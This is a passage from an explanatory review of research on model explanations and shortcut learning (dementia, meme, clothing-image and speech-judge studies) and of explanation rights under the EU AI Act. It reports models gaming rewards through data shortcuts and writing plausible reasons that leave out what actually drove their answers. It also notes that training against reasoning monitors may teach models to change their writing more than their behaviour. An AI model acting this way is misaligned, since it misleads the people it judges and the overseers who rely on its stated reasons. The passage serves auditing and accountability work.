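
Su and colleagues asked a clinical expert to rate a sample of the rationales, since bad rationales would be the simplest explanation. The average scores for logic, medical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record ranged from 7.0 to 8.7, apparently out of 10. These scores are one person's opinion, and the sample seems to have been small, since a single rationale accounted for much of the difference between the scores for men and women.

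They also put five worked examples with similar rationales into the prompts of models that had not been fine-tuned. Mean ROC-AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.552 with no examples and 0.563 when the models reasoned without examples. Su and colleagues conclude that the rationales contain useful information and that the harm comes from training models to reproduce them. However, each example also included a patient's record and a risk estimate, which could have helped on their own. Giving the models the same examples without the rationales would separate the two effects.

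Their proposed cause is a conflict between writing plausible explanations and distinguishing future patients from controls. A rationale for a future patient might cite diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. A clinician would accept that explanation because all three are recognised risk factors, but many controls have them too. To predict well, a model has to learn which histories are more common among future patients than among otherwise similar people.

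The models' scores fit this account. In the best label-only configuration, the entries linked to the largest increases in risk score included delirium, Parkinson's disease and cerebrovascular disease. The rationale-trained model also gave higher scores to people with some of these conditions, but the entries most strongly linked to its higher scores included corneal disorders and duodenal ulcers, which suggest poor general health more than approaching dementia.

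In some of its errors, the rationale-trained model dismissed real warning signs because the record contained no dementia diagnosis. This reason is accurate and medically relevant, but it carries no information about the label because no record in the dataset contains such a diagnosis. The histories of patients who were later diagnosed stop before their first diagnosis, and the controls never had one.

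### One label among a hundred tokens

Su and colleagues also blame the label's small share of the training loss. Suppose a rationale has 100 tokens, the label has one, and every token counts equally. The loss is then

(sum of the 100 rationale losses + label loss) / 101,

so the label has a weight of about 1%. If the model goes from giving the correct label a probability of 0.5 to giving it 0.9, the label loss falls by 0.59. If it instead gets slightly better at predicting the wording, so that the average loss on each rationale token falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the sum falls by 1.00. A barely noticeable improvement in phrasing therefore lowers the loss more than going from a coin flip to a confident, correct diagnosis.

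A small weight doesn't prevent the model from learning the label, since it could improve on both the label and the rationale. The order of the text creates a separate problem, because the correct rationale usually reveals the label during training. In use, the model must write its own rationale, and an early sentence about the wrong risk factor can lead it to the wrong answer.

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) found that both order and weight matter. They trained text-only models on Chinese language tasks such as topic classification and reading comprehension. The labels came from existing datasets, and college graduates reviewed the doubtful ones. A language model that was given the labels wrote the rationales. The table shows average scores over five tasks for models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

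| Training target | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate examples, one average loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate examples, separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Putting the label first recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy in the two smaller models and more in the largest. Changing the order doesn't change the label's share of the tokens, so that share can't explain the whole drop in accuracy in these tasks. Only the last method consistently beat label-only training. It puts the label and the rationale in separate training examples, averages the loss within each kind, and adds the two averages, so a one-token label counts as much as a whole rationale.

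When Shi and colleagues had the 7B model trained with separate losses write its rationale before answering, its score fell from 88.8 to 81.8. The most accurate approach was therefore to answer first and explain afterwards. In that order, the written explanation can't have contributed to the answer, though it could still accurately describe what did.

### Rewarding correct answers and checked reasoning

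Saha and colleagues propose rewarding good reasoning instead of having the model copy it. They start with the label-only model and train it further with GRPO. For each meme, the model writes eight responses, each of which describes the picture and caption, infers what they mean together, and gives a verdict. A small language model then scores the reasoning from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

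- Does the inference connect something specific in the picture with specific words in the caption?
- Does every step rest on evidence that the response has already stated?
- Does the verdict follow from the inference?

If q is the total divided by 9, the reward is

1 + 0.4q for a correct verdict, and −1 + 0.1q for a wrong one.

A correct answer therefore scores between 1 and 1.4, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.9. The printer rationale might score well for its reasoning, but its total would still be far below that of any correct answer.

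The checker can matter more than the 0.4 implies. When all eight verdicts are correct, only the reasoning scores differ, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even small differences into full-sized advantages. This will happen often on a dataset where the model is already right about 90% of the time.

The checker never receives the image, so it can't verify the model's description, and a response that invents a convincing detail can get full marks. Saha and colleagues withheld the image because judging whether a text is consistent is easier for a small model than judging a picture.

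| Training | MuPHI | FHM | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Labels, then rewards on answer | 95.8 | 77.9 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| Labels, then rewards on answer and reasoning | 96.9 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 67.7 |

The full reward did much better than rationale fine-tuning on all four datasets. On MuPHI and FHM, nearly all of its advantage over label-only training came from rewarding correct answers. The checker added 1.1 points on MuPHI, which is about one of the 96 test items. On Harm-C, rewarding answers alone lowered the score by 19 points, and adding the checker more than reversed the loss.

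Its lead over label-only training is less secure, because the earlier version's label-only scores on Harm-C (82.8) and Harm-P (88.8) are higher than any score for those datasets in this table.

The checker also didn't improve the scores of models trained on MuPHI on the other three datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 59.0 on them after label-only training, 62.6 with rewards on answers and 62.7 with the checker. For two other models, adding the checker lowered the average by 1.1 and 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. A language model that wasn't used in training rated the reasoning of all three models slightly higher with the checker.

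A shortcut in the captions may help explain why scores near 97 on MuPHI fall to the low 60s elsewhere. Many of the harmless captions came from a language model told to write positive phrases, while the harmful ones came from the original prompts. A model could learn to tell the two styles apart without combining the caption with the picture, and the checker would still give it full marks if it described both sensibly.

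### Correct answers, incoherent reasoning

Rewarding only the final answer can make reasoning much worse when the data contain a shortcut. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. One of their text datasets, ExploreToM, contains generated stories and questions about where people and objects are. Two simple rules answer 87% of the questions without considering what any character knows: if the story mentions only one room, choose that room, and if the question is about a container, choose the last one mentioned.

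They trained a 7B model on these stories with GRPO, rewarding a correct answer and the required format. Its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on similar stories, but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on another theory-of-mind dataset. Label-only fine-tuning had almost the same effect, with 95.8% accuracy on similar stories and 34.2% on the other dataset.

Language models also rated the written reasoning out of 10. Logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0, while "faithfulness" rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Zhong and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning sticks to the story without inventing events, not that it identifies what determined the answer. The trained model made true statements about the story that didn't form an argument for its answer, so a reader who checked each one against the story would have found almost nothing wrong.

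The same kind of reward had the opposite effect on datasets in which Zhong and colleagues found no shortcuts. On one of these, also text-only, logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3, and accuracy reached 89.1%, compared with 83.1% for label-only fine-tuning. On two datasets that combine video with text, reward-based training scored 83.3% and 81.1%, while label-only fine-tuning scored 74.3% and 75.2%. The label-only models started with a learning rate one-twentieth as high, which may explain some of the difference. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed some shortcuts.

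A checker like the one for memes would probably have penalised the incoherent reasoning, since one of its questions is whether the verdict follows from the inference. But the shortcut would still have been in the data, so the model could have kept choosing the last container mentioned and learned to write a coherent argument for that choice.

### Why rationales did no harm in the persuasion experiment

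The persuasion models also learned to write a rationale before the label, and they lost little or no accuracy, so this order doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Two differences between the tasks may explain why.

The first is how much of a rationale depends on the label. In the meme dataset, a harmful and a harmless example can share the same picture, so a description of the picture fits both equally well. In the dementia records, patients and controls share many of the same risk factors. A model can learn to write most of such a rationale without learning what separates the two labels. Persuasiveness is a judgment about what the image itself shows, so the details worth mentioning are more likely to differ between persuasive and unpersuasive images. The persuasiveness models also had several rationales for many of the images, each written from a different angle, while the meme and dementia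 models had one per example.

The second is how early the rationale reveals the label. Many of the persuasion rationales revealed it in their first few words. To predict those words, the model had to judge the image without any preceding rationale, much as in label-only training. GPT-5.4 had instructions not to state the label in its dementia rationales, and the three-step ones reached their conclusion only at the end. Shi and colleagues recovered accuracy by putting the label first, which fits this explanation.

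If this explanation is right, the rationales that protect accuracy are the ones that least resemble reasoning toward a decision. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. A more direct test would be to train on the same meme rationales twice, once with the verdict in the first sentence and once with it in the last.

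## Image classifiers and speech judges: explanations that look right but miss the cause

In two experiments from 2026, researchers changed one known cue at a time and checked whether a model's answer and its explanation reflected the change. One experiment used image classifiers whose explanations are highlighted pixels, and the other used audio models that judge speech and give written explanations. In both, a sensible-looking explanation was a poor indicator of what had changed the answer.

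### Clothing with planted shortcuts

In explanation-guided learning, developers train a model on markings of the relevant evidence as well as on labels, hoping it will use that evidence to reach the right answers. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this by planting shortcuts in images. They pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing onto photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the top-left corner, a particular type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. During training, the cue matched the clothing label in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the main test it matched in only 10%, the rate expected by chance. A model that learned to use only a cue with a 95% match would fall from 95% accuracy to 10%.

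The labels are clothing types from an existing dataset, and a program marked the outline of each object. The main model, ResNet18, is a small image classifier that Dembinsky and colleagues trained from scratch. It doesn't produce text, so the results apply to multimodal models only by analogy.

They added a guidance term to the usual loss:

total loss = label loss + λ × guidance loss,

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. One kind of guidance acts on the model's heat map, which records how much the score for an answer would change if each pixel changed very slightly. A penalty raises the loss when the heat map highlights pixels outside the object, or when its shape differs from the object's outline. Both versions of the penalty pull the highlighting onto the clothing.

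The other kind of guidance alters the images. In the more successful version, the model also trains on a copy of each picture in which a flat, average colour replaces everything except the object. The guidance loss is then the ordinary label loss on that copy. (A less successful version removes the object and trains the model to be unsure.)

### Why the highlighting can move without the model

A heat map of this kind measures the effect of tiny changes, and a cue can matter a great deal without responding to tiny changes. Suppose a classifier's score for "shirt" is

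2s + 6g(c).

Here s measures how much the object looks like a shirt, and c is the strength of the colour in the corner patch, from 0 to 1. The function g jumps from 0 to 1 as c passes 0.5 and is flat everywhere else. On an image with s = 1 and c = 1, slightly changing the patch doesn't affect the score, so the heat map lies entirely on the object and the penalty is zero. Yet removing the patch lowers the score by 6, while removing the object lowers it by only 2. Dembinsky and colleagues don't show that their models did exactly this, but a model could avoid the penalty this way and still keep the shortcut.

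Training on object-only copies is harder to satisfy in this way. The copies have no patch, so a model that relies on the patch can do no better on them than give each of the ten labels a probability of 10%, for a loss of about 2.30. To lower that loss, it has to learn what the clothing looks like. It could still follow the patch when one is present, because doing so lowers the loss on the original training images.

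The accuracy results fit this reasoning. Without guidance, models trained with a more reliable cue were less accurate once the cue was random, especially when the cue was the patch or the tint. Training on object-only copies raised accuracy on random cues by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the heat-map penalties raised it by at most 1.6. But the penalties increased the share of the heat map that fell on the object by up to 14 points on average, more than object-only training did.

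Object-only training helped most with the patch and with strongly predictive backgrounds, which are absent from the object-only copies. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains in the copies. None of the methods helped noticeably when the training images contained no shortcut.

These gains are probably somewhat too high, particularly the small ones. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ for each method and reported the one with the best accuracy on the random-cue test. Even a method with no effect would tend to show a small gain if only the best of five results were reported. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't choose λ this way, which was also a problem with task scrubbing for robots.

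They also tested the models on images with only the object or only the cue. Object-only training usually moved models toward relying on the object. But the training copies look like the object-only test images, so part of that improvement may come from practice with the format. Accuracy with a random cue is better evidence, because those images contain both the object and a misleading cue.

### Plausible heat maps and faithful ones

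If the penalties had made the models rely on the clothing, other ways of measuring importance should have shown it too. Dembinsky and colleagues compared six measures. In the three based on the same kind of tiny changes as the penalties, importance shifted clearly toward the object. In the other three, which hide parts of the image and record how the score changes, the shift was smaller and less consistent. The penalties therefore had their clearest effect on the kind of measurement they had optimised.

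To test faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues erased pixels step by step, starting with the most highlighted, and then repeated this starting with the least highlighted. With a faithful heat map, the model's answer should change early in the first case and late in the second. Their score is

Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³,

summed over n steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the original answer survives step i when the most highlighted pixels go first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same when the least highlighted go first. The cube gives early steps the most weight.

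The faithfulness score didn't reliably rise with accuracy or plausibility. When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, object-only training improved accuracy on random backgrounds and increased reliance on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six kinds of heat map. When the patch matched the label equally often, combining all the methods improved accuracy, reliance on the object and the heat maps' agreement with its outline, but the faithfulness score fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the highlighting had shifted toward the clothing more than the model's reliance had.

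An unguided model's explanation can instead be implausible but faithful, as when the model relies on the corner patch and its heat map highlights the patch. A developer can then see what is wrong. A penalty that moves the highlighting onto the clothing could hide the problem while leaving much of it in place.

The benchmark uses simple, artificial images, and real shortcuts may be harder to separate from the evidence. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found that the benefit of steering text classifiers' attention toward words that people had highlighted also depended on the task and the model.

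### Louder, wordier and happier speech

Developers use audio language models to compare speech generators, and sometimes to reward a generator during training. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) audited six of these judges. Four are versions of Qwen2.5-Omni that other researchers had fine-tuned to rate speech. At least two of those, both called SpeechJudge, learned from people's preferences between clips. The other two judges are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as released. Huo and colleagues didn't test Qwen2.5-Omni before fine-tuning, so the audit cannot show what fine-tuning added. The Gemini models shared several of the fine-tuned judges' preferences without that fine-tuning.

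Five of the judges can compare two clips. Huo and colleagues gave them pairs that differed in one controlled way, in both orders:

- For loudness, they made artificial speech 6 decibels louder, which roughly doubles the size of the sound wave and changes nothing else.
- For wording, they compared a short sentence with a fuller one of the same meaning, spoken by the same artificial voice. One pair was "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" and a longer version beginning "The name Perth has hence been used".
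- For liveliness, they used recordings of people reading the same sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices.

Fifteen listeners also judged 60 of the pairs for naturalness and quality. In the table, 50% means no preference, and a tie counts as half.

| Preferred clip | Listeners | Judges, average | Judges, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louder over original | 61.2% | 57.8% | 54.1–61.6% |
| Fuller wording over short | 54.7% | 70.7% | 57.0–84.6% |
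| Happy over neutral | 40.7% | 53.1% | 47.0–59.8% |
| Sad over neutral | 21.7% | 40.3% | 32.8–55.5% |

All five judges favoured louder speech, but the listeners favoured it slightly more. The original clips were also fairly quiet, 7 decibels below the level Huo and colleagues chose for the emotional recordings. Whether loudness is a shortcut here depends on the judge's purpose. It may be right to count loudness when predicting people's ratings, but it should not count when picking the better speech generator, since any developer could win by turning up the volume.

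The preference for fuller wording is a clearer fault, because the judges' preference was much stronger than the listeners', which was not distinguishable from 50%. Length alone doesn't explain it. When Huo and colleagues padded the short sentence with silence to match the fuller one's length, the padded clip beat the short one only 41% of the time on average. A clip that repeated the short sentence won 46% of the time. Instructing Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length only lowered its preference for fuller wording from 70.1% to 69.5%.

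These preferences often did not show up in scores for single clips. SQ-LLM, one of the fine-tuned judges, gave the louder clips the same scores as the originals but chose them in 59.1% of direct comparisons, so a developer who checked only the scores would have missed the effect.

### How often the reasons named the change

Five of the six judges explain their verdicts. Huo and colleagues searched the explanations for words that name each change, such as "volume" or "quiet" for loudness. They didn't run every search on every judge.

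| Change | Judges searched | Explanations that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | UniSRM | under 1% |
| Silence added at both ends | UniSRM | about 1% |
| Fuller wording | Three judges | 0–3% |
| Repeated speech | Four judges | 5.7–27.9% |

The judges also rarely named the right emotion. They relied on general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody" (the rhythm and melody of speech), which appeared in all of UniSRM's explanations for loudness and silence.

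The loudness figure is weaker evidence than it seems. UniSRM, another fine-tuned judge, preferred the louder clip 57.5% of the time, so loudness probably didn't decide most of its comparisons, and an explanation doesn't need to mention a cue that had no effect. Silence is a much better test. When Huo and colleagues added one second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM's preference for that clip fell to 6.9%. The silence must have decided most of those comparisons, but UniSRM hardly ever mentioned it.

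The judges' explanations sometimes correctly identified repetition in a clip. For three of the four judges, the repeated clip also lost more often when the explanation mentioned the repetition. With UniSRM, for example, it lost 80.6% of those comparisons and 45.1% of the others. A mention of repetition therefore gave some information about the verdict, but repetition could still have affected the verdict when the explanation didn't mention it.

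### Agreeing with a verdict and naming its cause

Suppose a judge prefers clip B, which is louder, and writes that B sounds clearer and more natural. When an experimenter makes clip A the louder one, the judge prefers A and gives the same reasons. Each explanation agrees with its verdict, but neither mentions volume, which decided both verdicts.

An agreement check compares two parts of the same output. The consistency score in the persuasion experiment worked this way, and Huo and colleagues note that SpeechJudge's makers had found its preferences usually matched its stated reasons. Finding the cause of an output requires comparing outputs for different inputs, so an explanation can pass every agreement check without ever identifying the cause.

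An explanation can mislead even when it mentions real features of the sound. One SpeechJudge model compared a neutral and a sad reading of the same sentence by the same speaker, and scored them 9 and 2. Its explanation cited the sad clip's flat intonation, slow pace and pauses, and called the clip "highly artificial and robotic", although it was a recording of a person. The model had treated features of sad speech as flaws of synthetic speech. Listeners also strongly preferred neutral speech, so the preference itself was not unusual.

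Counting words is a limited test of causes, because a term like "prosody" might refer to the change the researchers made, and a cue can shape an explanation without appearing in it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava on written reasoning that failed to mention a hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test passed other measures of faithfulness. A missing mention therefore doesn't prove that the model invented its reasons, but a developer reading UniSRM's explanations still would not learn to trim the silence.

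### When text overrides sound or image

Audio judges can also take their answer from text in the prompt. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave judges each recording with a deliberately wrong label. On recordings of actors performing eight emotions, Gemini 3 Flash repeated the wrong emotion in 58–85% of cases and GPT-Audio in 45–99%, depending on where the label stood in the prompt. When the label named the wrong language, Gemini 3 Flash never repeated it, and GPT-Audio did so in at most 27% of cases.

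The difference probably reflects what the judges can detect from audio. Given only the recordings, both identified the language almost perfectly, but Gemini 3 Flash got only 47% of the emotions right and GPT-Audio 29%. Following a supplied label is reasonable when a judge can't detect something from the audio, as long as the label is usually right. But the judge's agreement with human ratings is then weak evidence of how well it processes the audio.

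Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, ran a similar test with images and also examined the written reasoning. They tested five open models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The questions were about counting and where things are, so they needed no expert knowledge. In some tests, the researchers added a caption to the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. In others, they wrote a false first step of reasoning and had the model continue from it.

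Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. Adding a doubt after the caption, such as "I might be wrong", recovered some of the loss. A correct caption raised accuracy, and adding a doubt after it lowered accuracy. The models evidently gave weight to the text and how confident it sounded, even though the image was enough to answer the question. Offering "I'm not sure" as an option tended to lower accuracy further.

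Zhao and colleagues then had another language model check whether the conclusion of each piece of reasoning matched the final answer. They call this faithfulness, though it measures only consistency. When they planted a false first step, many of the correct answers came with reasoning that supported a different option. The models that best withstood misleading text were also the least consistent, even on unaltered questions. The mismatches on unaltered questions matter more in practice, because reasoning doesn't normally start from a planted false step.

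A mismatch is strong evidence that the written conclusion didn't determine the answer, but a match is much weaker evidence that it did. In another test, Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning altogether. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by 5 to 6 points in the other two, so the models rarely needed their apparent explanations to answer these simple questions.

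Four proprietary models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, lost less accuracy and were more consistent, but they still made errors when reconciling the caption with the picture. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption. Such reasoning can lead coherently to its answer and pass a consistency check even though the caption has changed the model's description of the image.

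### Training the written reasoning itself

To see how such mismatches develop, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on roughly 47,000 questions about space and counting. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for following the required format. Accuracy rose during training, while the share of responses with consistent reasoning generally fell.

They then added a caption or a first reasoning step to 40% of the training questions, half of them correct and half wrong. The model answered questions with misleading captions almost as accurately as unaltered ones, but its consistency still declined. Consistency held when they gave credit only for correct answers that agreed with the reasoning. But when they combined this reward with the added captions and first steps, the model followed the correct ones, an easy way to earn full credit, instead of learning to tell which were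 true. Results varied so much between random seeds that the differences between training recipes are uncertain.

Training on a model's written reasoning may also make that reasoning less reliable for monitoring, since the model might learn to change what it writes more than what it does. According to its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning, to keep the reasoning useful for spotting misbehaviour.

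## The EU AI Act: what people judged by such systems are owed

The EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation when an AI system contributes to a decision about them. It doesn't explicitly require anyone to check that the explanation identifies what determined the system's output. Someone who loses a job offer because of a shortcut could therefore receive a clear, sensible explanation that leaves the shortcut out.

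The Act divides most duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, such as employers and hospitals, who use them. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as in hiring or education. Others are because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products.

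### What applies, and since when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for hiring tools had been due to start on 2 August 2026.

| Provision | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Nobody may market or use AI to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
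| Article 50(3) | Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026, though this is open to dispute |
| Articles 13, 14 and 15 | Providers must inform deployers, make human oversight possible, and achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy | 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, 2 August 2028 for medical devices |

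The dispute over whether Article 86 already applies comes from how the legislators wrote the postponement. The amended timetable in Article 113 postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the Annex III systems high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An employer could therefore argue that it owes no explanations until December 2027, while an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and that the legislators did not change the date for Article 86.

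Under the 2026 regulation, a provider that lawfully puts a model of hiring tool on the market before the high-risk requirements apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

Developers will find it hard to keep a hiring tool out of the Act's high-risk category. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool can be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the decision, provided the tool's output heavily influences which candidates advance. The Act exempts some minor or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that these exemptions never cover systems that profile people.

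Patients get less from the Act than job applicants do. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so a patient has no right under it to an explanation if the diagnostic aid is high-risk only because it is a medical device. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law, including medical device law, protects people well enough to replace parts of Articles 9 to 15. For robots that count as machinery, the 2026 regulation moves the equivalent requirements into machinery law, where they are due to apply by August 2028.

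### Reading emotions

The ban on emotion recognition covers "the areas of workplace and education institutions" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). The Commission's guidelines apply it to emotions inferred from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice patterns (HCAMag, *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*) and extend it to job candidates (Lewis Silkin, *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices*, 2025). Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*).

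The law firm Freshfields lists anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust as examples of the emotions covered. Conscientiousness is a personality trait rather than an emotion, so a tool that rates only personality probably falls outside the ban, though it would still be high-risk when used in hiring. Recital 18 of the Act also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects only pain in a person's voice would not count as emotion recognition.

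Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal if the deployer tells people about it and follows other laws, notably those on data protection, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* explains. A call centre barred from using such a system on its staff could therefore use it on callers. But the notice need not include the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Callers would learn that the system was running, but not necessarily what it concluded about them or which cues it used.

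### Is there an evidence trail for every prediction?

According to Kang and colleagues, who built the personality benchmark, the Act treats hiring and education tools that judge personality as high-risk, and it requires "an explainable evidence trail" for every prediction such a tool makes in use. They are broadly right about the high-risk classification, although it doesn't apply yet, but the evidence requirement they describe goes well beyond the Act's text.

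Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider might attach evidence to each rating, or it could argue that a description of the scale and its error rates is enough for deployers to interpret the ratings.

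The instructions must also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret the system's logs. The logs come closest to a record of how a rating was reached, but they record events in the system's operation, so a log could show that the tool rated an applicant at 10:14 using version 3 of the model without showing which gesture or phrase supported the rating.

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* does concern individuals, but it covers decisions, and a prediction alone doesn't trigger it. A person has the right to an explanation if all of the following hold:

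- A deployer made a decision about them on the basis of output from an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure).
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones.
- They consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions under EU or national law, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent. A piece published by AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a similar one.

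### An applicant in front of a bare wall

Suppose that all the high-risk rules now apply, and that a provider fine-tunes a multimodal model on recruiters' ratings of recorded interviews. Applicants who sat in offices tended to get higher ratings, and the model has learned to use the background. A woman records her interview in front of a bare wall. The tool gives her 58 points, and the employer automatically rejects everyone below 60. The tool's written reason is that her answers were brief and showed little initiative. Some of her answers were brief. The same interview would have scored 66 with an office behind her, but nobody has tested this.

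Article 26 requires the employer to tell her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* describes. If she asks for an explanation under Article 86, the employer can truthfully tell her that the tool scored her interview, that the cutoff was 60 and that no person reviewed the result, which is useful because it shows how much depended on the score. The employer would probably also pass on the tool's reason, and she would conclude that she should have talked more. She could argue that a false reason isn't a "meaningful" explanation, but she would first have to find out that it was false.

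If the tool had also inferred fear or sadness from her face or voice, the employer would probably have broken the ban in Article 5, and she could object without knowing which cue lowered her score.

The employer has the provider's instructions. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these instructions to declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. But the declared figure might measure agreement with recruiters on interviews from the same collection as the training data, where the background shortcut works. If the provider had swapped the backgrounds and found a large effect, Article 13 would require it to disclose this as a known circumstance affecting accuracy. If it never ran the test, disclosure would depend on whether the effect was foreseeable, and a regulator could reasonably argue that it was, because background shortcuts are well known.

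The employer must also be able to oversee the tool. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. In this case, the employer rejects applicants without reviewing the decisions. But even a recruiter who reviewed each rejection would see a short interview and a reason that fits it. She might notice the pattern only by comparing many rejected applicants.

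A regulator has the best chance of finding the cue. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains that anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The Act gives that authority access to the provider's documentation and training data. A body that protects fundamental rights can request documents through the authority and, under the 2024 text of Article 77, can also ask the authority to arrange technical testing if the documents aren't enough. Testers could then change the backgrounds and compare the scores.

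Even then, the legal standard is loose. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, consistent performance, and as much resilience as possible to errors and inconsistencies. It sets no minimum accuracy and specifies no test for shortcuts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. The more basic difficulty is that nobody will test whether the model relies on the background unless someone suspects it does, and the explanation has given the applicant no reason to suspect it.

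### Can a human overseer catch the mistake?

Chen (2025), in *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology*, studied how eight radiologists used an AI system that detects prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first study, they diagnosed each of 75 cases alone, saw the AI's prediction, and then gave a final diagnosis. With the AI, they did better on average than alone but worse than the AI by itself, so disagreeing with it must have done more harm than good overall.

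Before the second study, each radiologist received a summary of her own results, including how often she had changed her mind because of the AI and whether those changes were right. The radiologists then diagnosed 100 cases with the AI's prediction visible from the start. Their average score rose but stayed below the AI's. The feedback may have helped them judge when to rely on the AI, but the change in procedure could also explain the improvement.

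These radiologists saw the AI's prediction and an outline of the suspected lesion but no written reasons, so the studies can't show whether reasons help people notice when a model is wrong. They do show that trained experts can find it hard to tell when to follow an AI system. Following the AI more often would have raised average accuracy in these studies, but could lower it with a model that relied on a shortcut and was used at a new hospital.

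In a theoretical account of explanations, Chen also distinguishes a person's understanding of how the model decides from her understanding of the right answer and of where the model goes wrong. An explanation derived from the model can, on its own, improve her understanding of how it decides. It can improve the other two only when combined with what she already knows about the task.

The rejected applicant's case fits this. If the explanation had been "there was a bare wall behind her", a recruiter would have seen the mistake immediately, because walls have nothing to do with the job. But "little initiative" is an ordinary ground for rejecting someone, so the recruiter can't spot the mistake from what she knows about the job, and she may well trust the score more after reading the explanation. Similarly, in the persuasion experiment, an answer with a valid rationale was barely more likely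 to be right than any other answer.

### Published test results or individual reasons

One response is to rely less on explanations of single decisions and more on published tests. Suppose the provider runs 1,000 recorded interviews through the tool twice, once with a bare wall behind every applicant and once with an office. With the wall, 400 applicants pass. With the office, 180 of the 600 who had failed pass, and 20 of the 400 who had passed fail. This is strong evidence that the background affects the scores, and it doesn't depend on anything the model writes about itself.

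Such a test could protect every later applicant, including those who never ask for an explanation. Its results might also become public, because the Act's 2024 text requires providers of most Annex III systems to file their instructions for use in a public EU database. An applicant who knew which tool was used to assess her might be able to look them up there. But a single accuracy figure wouldn't help her much. The provider would have to publish results from tests in which the likely shortcuts no longer match the labels, which the Act doesn't explicitly require.

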